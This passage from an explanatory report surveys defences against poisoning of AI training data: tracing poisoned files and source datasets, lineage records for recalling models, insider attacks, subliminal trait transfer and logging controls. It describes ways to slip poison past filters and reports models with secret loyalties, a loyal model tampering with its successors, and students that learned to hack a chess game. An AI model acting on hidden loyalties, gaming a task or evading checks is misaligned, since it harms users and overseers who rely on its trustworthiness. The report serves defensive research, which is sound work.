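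Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware, at least 98.4% of the examples the method singled out were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one machine. The team also tried to defeat its own method. In the worst case in its tables, extra examples placed between the clean and poisoned ones lowered the first figure from 99.8% to 94.1%. (The paper's summary puts the largest drop at under 4%.)

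This search finds the poisoned examples but not who supplied them. Shan and colleagues expected investigators to look the examples up in provenance logs, which could lead to a bad supplier or a hacked server, but they didn't test that step. Their method depends on data version control, or something equivalent, because the investigator needs the full training set exactly as it was when the model was trained.

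#### Tracing malicious code

The method doesn't transfer well to language models that write code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Their system, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%.

CodeTracer starts from malicious code that a user has reported. A large language model describes what is unsafe about it, a search program picks the 500 most similar files in the fine-tuning data, and the language model checks each one for the same unsafe behavior. A search costs about 33 cents. In the main tests, most attacks used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer identified, the attacks worked at most 3% of the time.

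Gao and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.00 in one of these tests, which is correct to two decimal places. But CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files out of 80,000, twice the number of poisoned ones, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. These errors are harmless if the developer only wants to delete the flagged files, but they matter a great deal if the developer then looks up who contributed each file and accuses them.

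CodeTracer also relies on poisoned files containing the behaviour they cause. It would probably fail on data like Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which taught a model to answer in German without containing any German. It relies on honest problem reports too, so an attacker could invent one to get somebody else's code removed.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes another approach, which compares training examples by their effect on the model's internal representations. The method identified poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision in a fine-tuning set of 5,000, of which 250 (5%) were poisoned. Older methods, which rely on how each example would adjust the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. The test doesn't show that the method could find 250 poisoned examples among hundreds of millions, which would be much harder.

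#### Tracing to a source instead of a file

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, argue that developers should trace a model's bad behaviour to whole datasets, since those are what they usually audit or remove. Their system needs a record of which dataset each training example came from. During training, the model learns to end its answer with the name of the source dataset when the prompt starts with a special marker. A developer can later add the marker to any prompt and check which dataset name the model outputs.

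With five quite different datasets and two 8-billion-parameter models, the built-in method identified the correct dataset about 96% of the time. A separate small model that guessed the dataset from the answers was right about 98% of the time, but the built-in method held up better when the answers were single letters. Developers could also tell the model to refuse questions related to one source, which it did almost every time while still answering questions related to the others.

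Mo and colleagues didn't use poisoned data in these tests. They say that removing individual examples often fails to eliminate a dataset's influence, which may be true of general habits such as rudeness. Gao and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for backdoors, since removing a few dozen files was enough. Naming the dataset would also be of limited use if it were Common Crawl.

Tracing an attack to its source is most natural in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each participant sends changes to the model to a coordinator, which therefore already knows who sent what. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) use this information to identify the participants behind an attack. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically require the coordinator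 to store the changes during training.

### From a poisoned file to the models that need recalling

Once investigators have found a poisoned file, they can use lineage records to work out which models it may have affected. Suppose the file entered a dataset in version 2, and somebody removed it in version 4 while tidying up. A company has five models:

| Model | How the company made it | Could the file have affected it? |
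|---|---|---|
| A | Trained on version 1 | No |
| B | Trained on version 3 | Yes |
| C | Fine-tuned from B on clean data | Yes, through B |
| D | Trained from scratch on version 4 | No |
| E | Made by averaging the weights of C and D | Yes, through C |

If the company's records contained only dataset names, a search would return A, B and D, two of which are fine. It would miss C and E, whose own training data was clean. To find the right models, the company needs to know the exact dataset version used in each training run and the parents of each model, including any whose outputs it learned from. Because processing changes a file's hash, investigators also have to follow the recorded inputs and outputs of each step.

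The models on the resulting list may not all be poisoned. If the company trained B on a random tenth of version 3, that sample may not have included the file. If the attacker had planted 250 files, the sample would have included about 25 of them, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests. A log of every training batch would show which files the company used to train B. Even then, someone should try the trigger on each model before deciding whether to withdraw it.

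### Evidence from real organisations

In all these studies, researchers played the attacker. None compared organisations that use ML-BOMs or data version control with organisations that don't, so the studies can't show whether organisations that use these tools suffer less poisoning.

It would be hard to do a good comparison of poisoning incidents at companies with and without good provenance records. Companies with good records are more likely to notice poisoned data, so they might report more incidents even if they had fewer. They probably also spend more on filtering and testing, which would make it hard to tell whether the records caused any difference.

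It would be easier to measure how fast a company can respond. An outside team could pick a harmless file in an old dataset, declare it poisoned, and time how long the company takes to list every model trained on it. Comparing that list with the correct one would also show how many models the company's records had missed.

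## Insiders and model-generated data

Suppose an engineer at an AI company adds 250 examples to a fine-tuning dataset that she is allowed to edit. The version control system saves her name and the date, the pipeline signs a statement about the new version, and the training program checks the signature before it starts. The record is complete and authentic, but the data is still unsafe if she wrote the examples to plant a backdoor. Accurately recorded data can also be harmful without anyone intending it, because a model that writes training examples can pass on a trait that no reader could find in them.

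### People with permission

Most data used after pretraining comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that poisoning it will usually require inside access. User feedback is an exception, since outsiders could give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's worst answers. An insider can also read the filters' code and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this private data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the web.

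According to Anthropic, defenders have an advantage because an attacker must commit to the poisoned samples before anyone inspects them. Inside access weakens this advantage, because an attacker who can run the filter can test samples on it first, and one who knows when the inspection takes place can add samples afterwards.

One motive for such an attack is to create a secret loyalty, where a model advances the interests of a particular person, company or government without its users or other overseers knowing. In the most worrying version, the model looks for opportunities to do this without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought models weren't yet capable of this but might be soon. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train narrower versions into open-weight models in a way that evades tests of the models' outputs.

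The potential harm grows once AI does most of a company's AI research. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a secretly loyal model could then tamper with its successors to give them the same loyalty.

Senior executives are a particular risk because they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Junior engineers handle the data directly and draw less attention. An AI agent that prepares data has about the same access as an engineer, so the company's logs should identify both the agent and the person who started it.

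### How much poison a filter has to miss

A very good filter might seem to be enough protection. Banerjee and Aarne use a short calculation to show why it isn't. They start from Souly and colleagues' result that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, and assume 1,150 tokens per document:

250 × 1,150 ≈ 287,000 tokens

If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, one document in 1,000 gets through, so the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much:

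287,000 × 1,000 = 287 million tokens

They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all. The attacker's share would be 0.00029%.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still work on a model almost 400 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document and never removes clean text. Document length matters less. Using Souly and colleagues' total of about 420,000 tokens would raise the answer to 420 million.

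Poison that makes up a tiny share of the corpus can still take a lot of work to produce. The attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents, and the filter would catch 249,750 of them. A developer who looked through the discarded text might notice so many documents with the same odd phrase. But real filters also remove clean text. If this one wrongly removed 0.1% of the corpus, the discarded text would include about 100 billion harmless tokens, and only 0.3% of it would be poison.

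An insider who adds data after the filter has run needs only the original 250 documents. Closing that route would force them to add data before the filter runs, which would take 1,000 times as much work unless they can write examples that pass it.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Filters also need something to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, ran a version of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

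1. They instructed the model to love cats and think about them all the time. This was the teacher.
2. They gave the teacher short lists of random numbers and asked it to add ten more to each.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, and kept 100,000.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those replies.
5. They asked the student which animal it loved.

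The original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, and the students did so in 42%. When a teacher had been told to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers. At least for cats, the students seem to have learned the subject more reliably than the teacher's opinion of it.

More worrying behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. They also made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

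In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers alone. In another test, the team trained a student on only the text of 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also usually faded when they tested a student with a different system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) from the one used in training. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a preference to transfer while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model.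 So LoRA isn't strictly necessary, though a result from such a small model is weak evidence of how often the effect would occur in a large one.

### Why the teacher belongs in the record

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think the signal depends mostly on accidental connections in a model's weights. An instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, for reasons unrelated to cats. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so learning to pick those numbers also pushes it towards loving cats. A human reader doesn't have those connections and so can't see the preference in the numbers.

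To test whether the signal depended on meaning, researchers added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaning. They don't regard this as proof that accidental connections are the only cause.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a compatible explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar push. Different models represent the same concept differently, so a push that fits one model's numbers may not fit another's.

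This would explain why Cloud and colleagues could pass on a preference between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A shared base is not always essential, however, contrary to Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion. Tang and colleagues showed this by training many students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal and comparing them with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

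| How the student's original model compared with the teacher's | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
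| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

A shared base makes the effect much stronger and more reliable, but large transfers occasionally happen without one. The models were small, so a developer shouldn't treat the percentages as estimates for its own models.

Shuffling the data doesn't reliably clean it either. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number, 40–92% of the effect survived in Pythia.

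If readers can't distinguish harmful number lists from harmless ones, the developer has to know who wrote them. The teacher's name and the hash of its weights aren't enough. Amjith and colleagues' teacher had exactly the same weights as the original model, and only its instructions were different. A useful record would therefore include:

- the exact checkpoint that wrote each example;
- its full system prompt and any other changes to its behaviour;
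- the base model it came from, so that the developer can see whether the student shares it.

The ML-BOM formats leave open whether a model that writes training examples is an ancestor of the model trained on them or only a tool. It should count as an ancestor, because it can pass its traits on to that model.

The record won't show whether the teacher has a harmful trait, so somebody still has to audit the models. Amjith and colleagues could identify nearly every student's trait from the change in its weights. Their method requires the developer to have kept that change or the weights from before and after training. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poison that survived every content filter they tested, and recommend combining provenance with audits of both data and models.

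### Keeping untracked data out of a training run

Forethought's preferred plan for AI companies, "Plan A", has three parts. The company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits each trained model, and tracks all training data in a way that nobody can secretly alter. Banerjee and Aarne go into more detail about what to record. Together, the proposals call for roughly these controls:

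| Control | What the company logs | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who, or which AI agent, opened or changed a dataset or filter | Someone using a colleague's account |
| Approval | Who requested a change, who else approved it, and where the data came from | Two people working together, or an approver who doesn't look |
| Hashes | Each dataset version approved for a run, with regular rechecks | Data that was already harmful when the company approved it |
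| Consumption | Every batch the training program used, and at which step | A program that logs one batch and trains on another |

The company then has to compare what it approved with what the program used. Suppose it approves 40,000 examples for a fine-tuning run and plans to use each twice, for a total of 80,000 uses. The log shows 80,500 uses and contains 250 examples that aren't on the approved list. The company can hold back the model, find the steps where those examples appeared, and check who had access at the time.

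The comparison can reveal other changes. If approved examples never appear in the log, somebody may have removed safety training. If one dataset appears five times instead of twice, somebody has changed the mixture.

Training software shuffles and joins examples, so the hash of a batch won't match any file on the approved list. The company has to either log how the software assembled each batch, or hash each example in its final form and record which original it came from.

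An engineer who can edit the training program might make it log false hashes. Liu and Sharma's system could catch this by repeating randomly chosen training steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* describes another approach, a proof of concept that uses a computer's security chip to tie the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its outputs.

Data that a model generates during reinforcement learning needs different treatment, because nobody can approve it in advance. The company can instead approve the tasks and the scoring program, then log each attempt with the checkpoint that produced it. Forethought suggests extra caution with any data created partway through training, since an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor data to it.

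Filters need similar protection. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve any change to a filter. They also suggest planting samples that the filter should catch, because if these get through, somebody may have weakened or replaced it.

These approvals offer little protection against an executive who can waive them. One remedy is to send a record of every waiver to someone the executive does not control, such as an external auditor.

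Tracking data is also of limited use if an attacker can replace the finished model. This attack requires no data poisoning, and Forethought thinks it would probably be the easiest one against a company that only audits its models.

### What developers say they do

No leading developer appears to have publicly disclosed whether it compares the data it approved with the data its training runs used. The public summaries that the EU and California require cover the sources of training data but include little about who inside the company can change it.

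Outsiders have offered only impressions of frontier companies' controls. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that these companies audit their models but neither track all training data nor reliably prevent swaps. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, expresses a lack of confidence that they have the necessary monitoring and logs. Neither source cites internal evidence. A company might also have good controls that it hasn't disclosed, so an outside auditor would have to check.

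### Cost, speed and secrecy

The storage needed depends on how much a company records. Banerjee and Aarne discuss keeping the weights, gradients (the adjustments calculated at each step), settings and data batches for every training step, and acknowledge that storage would be a problem. For the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, with a million tokens per step and two bytes per weight, saving the weights alone at every step would take about 6.8 petabytes, while hashes of the batches would take about 8 megabytes. Logging every batch's hash and saving the full weights only occasionally is a sensible compromise.

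Delays are harder to avoid, because researchers constantly try out new data and would have to wait for a colleague's approval each time. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their measures would reduce productivity, and that this discourages companies from adopting them. A company could let researchers experiment freely and require approval only for models that it plans to release or use widely. But subliminal learning creates a loophole, because an experimental model could generate training data for one of these models. The company would therefore need to require approval for that data too.

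If each team knows only its own part of the filtering system, a single insider can't easily design poisoned data that gets through all of it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this secrecy may also make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system. A complete data log raises a similar problem, because it would be valuable to a competitor or a spy, but someone independent of the people it monitors has to be able to read it.

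In a note, Forethought estimates that companies will more likely than not be tracking all their training data by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier. It expects companies to be less prepared if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

### The defenders' advantages

The LessWrong essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model develops harmful goals without anyone intending it. It gives five reasons:

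- **Practice.** Defenders could carry out the attack themselves and study the traces it leaves. The essay describes this as a weak claim.
- **Instructions.** An attacker would probably direct an AI researcher to do the work, so the company could concentrate on monitoring what people tell such systems to do.
- **Other companies' models.** One attacker is unlikely to compromise every developer, so models from different companies could check each other's work.
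- **Removal.** A company that catches an attacker can keep that person out, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run.
- **A short list of suspects.** Auditors can test whether a model favours particular people. The essay estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 more if the list covers all the insiders with relevant access.

Some of these advantages are unreliable. Monitoring the instructions given to AI systems wouldn't catch an engineer who adds 250 examples by hand. Checking models against each other works only while several companies have models of similar ability, and according to the essay, it is more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

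Data records would help most with removing attackers, because the access and approval logs could show who added the harmful examples. The risk of being identified may deter an employee who would lose a career or face prosecution, but it is less of a deterrent to a foreign government, which can recruit somebody else.
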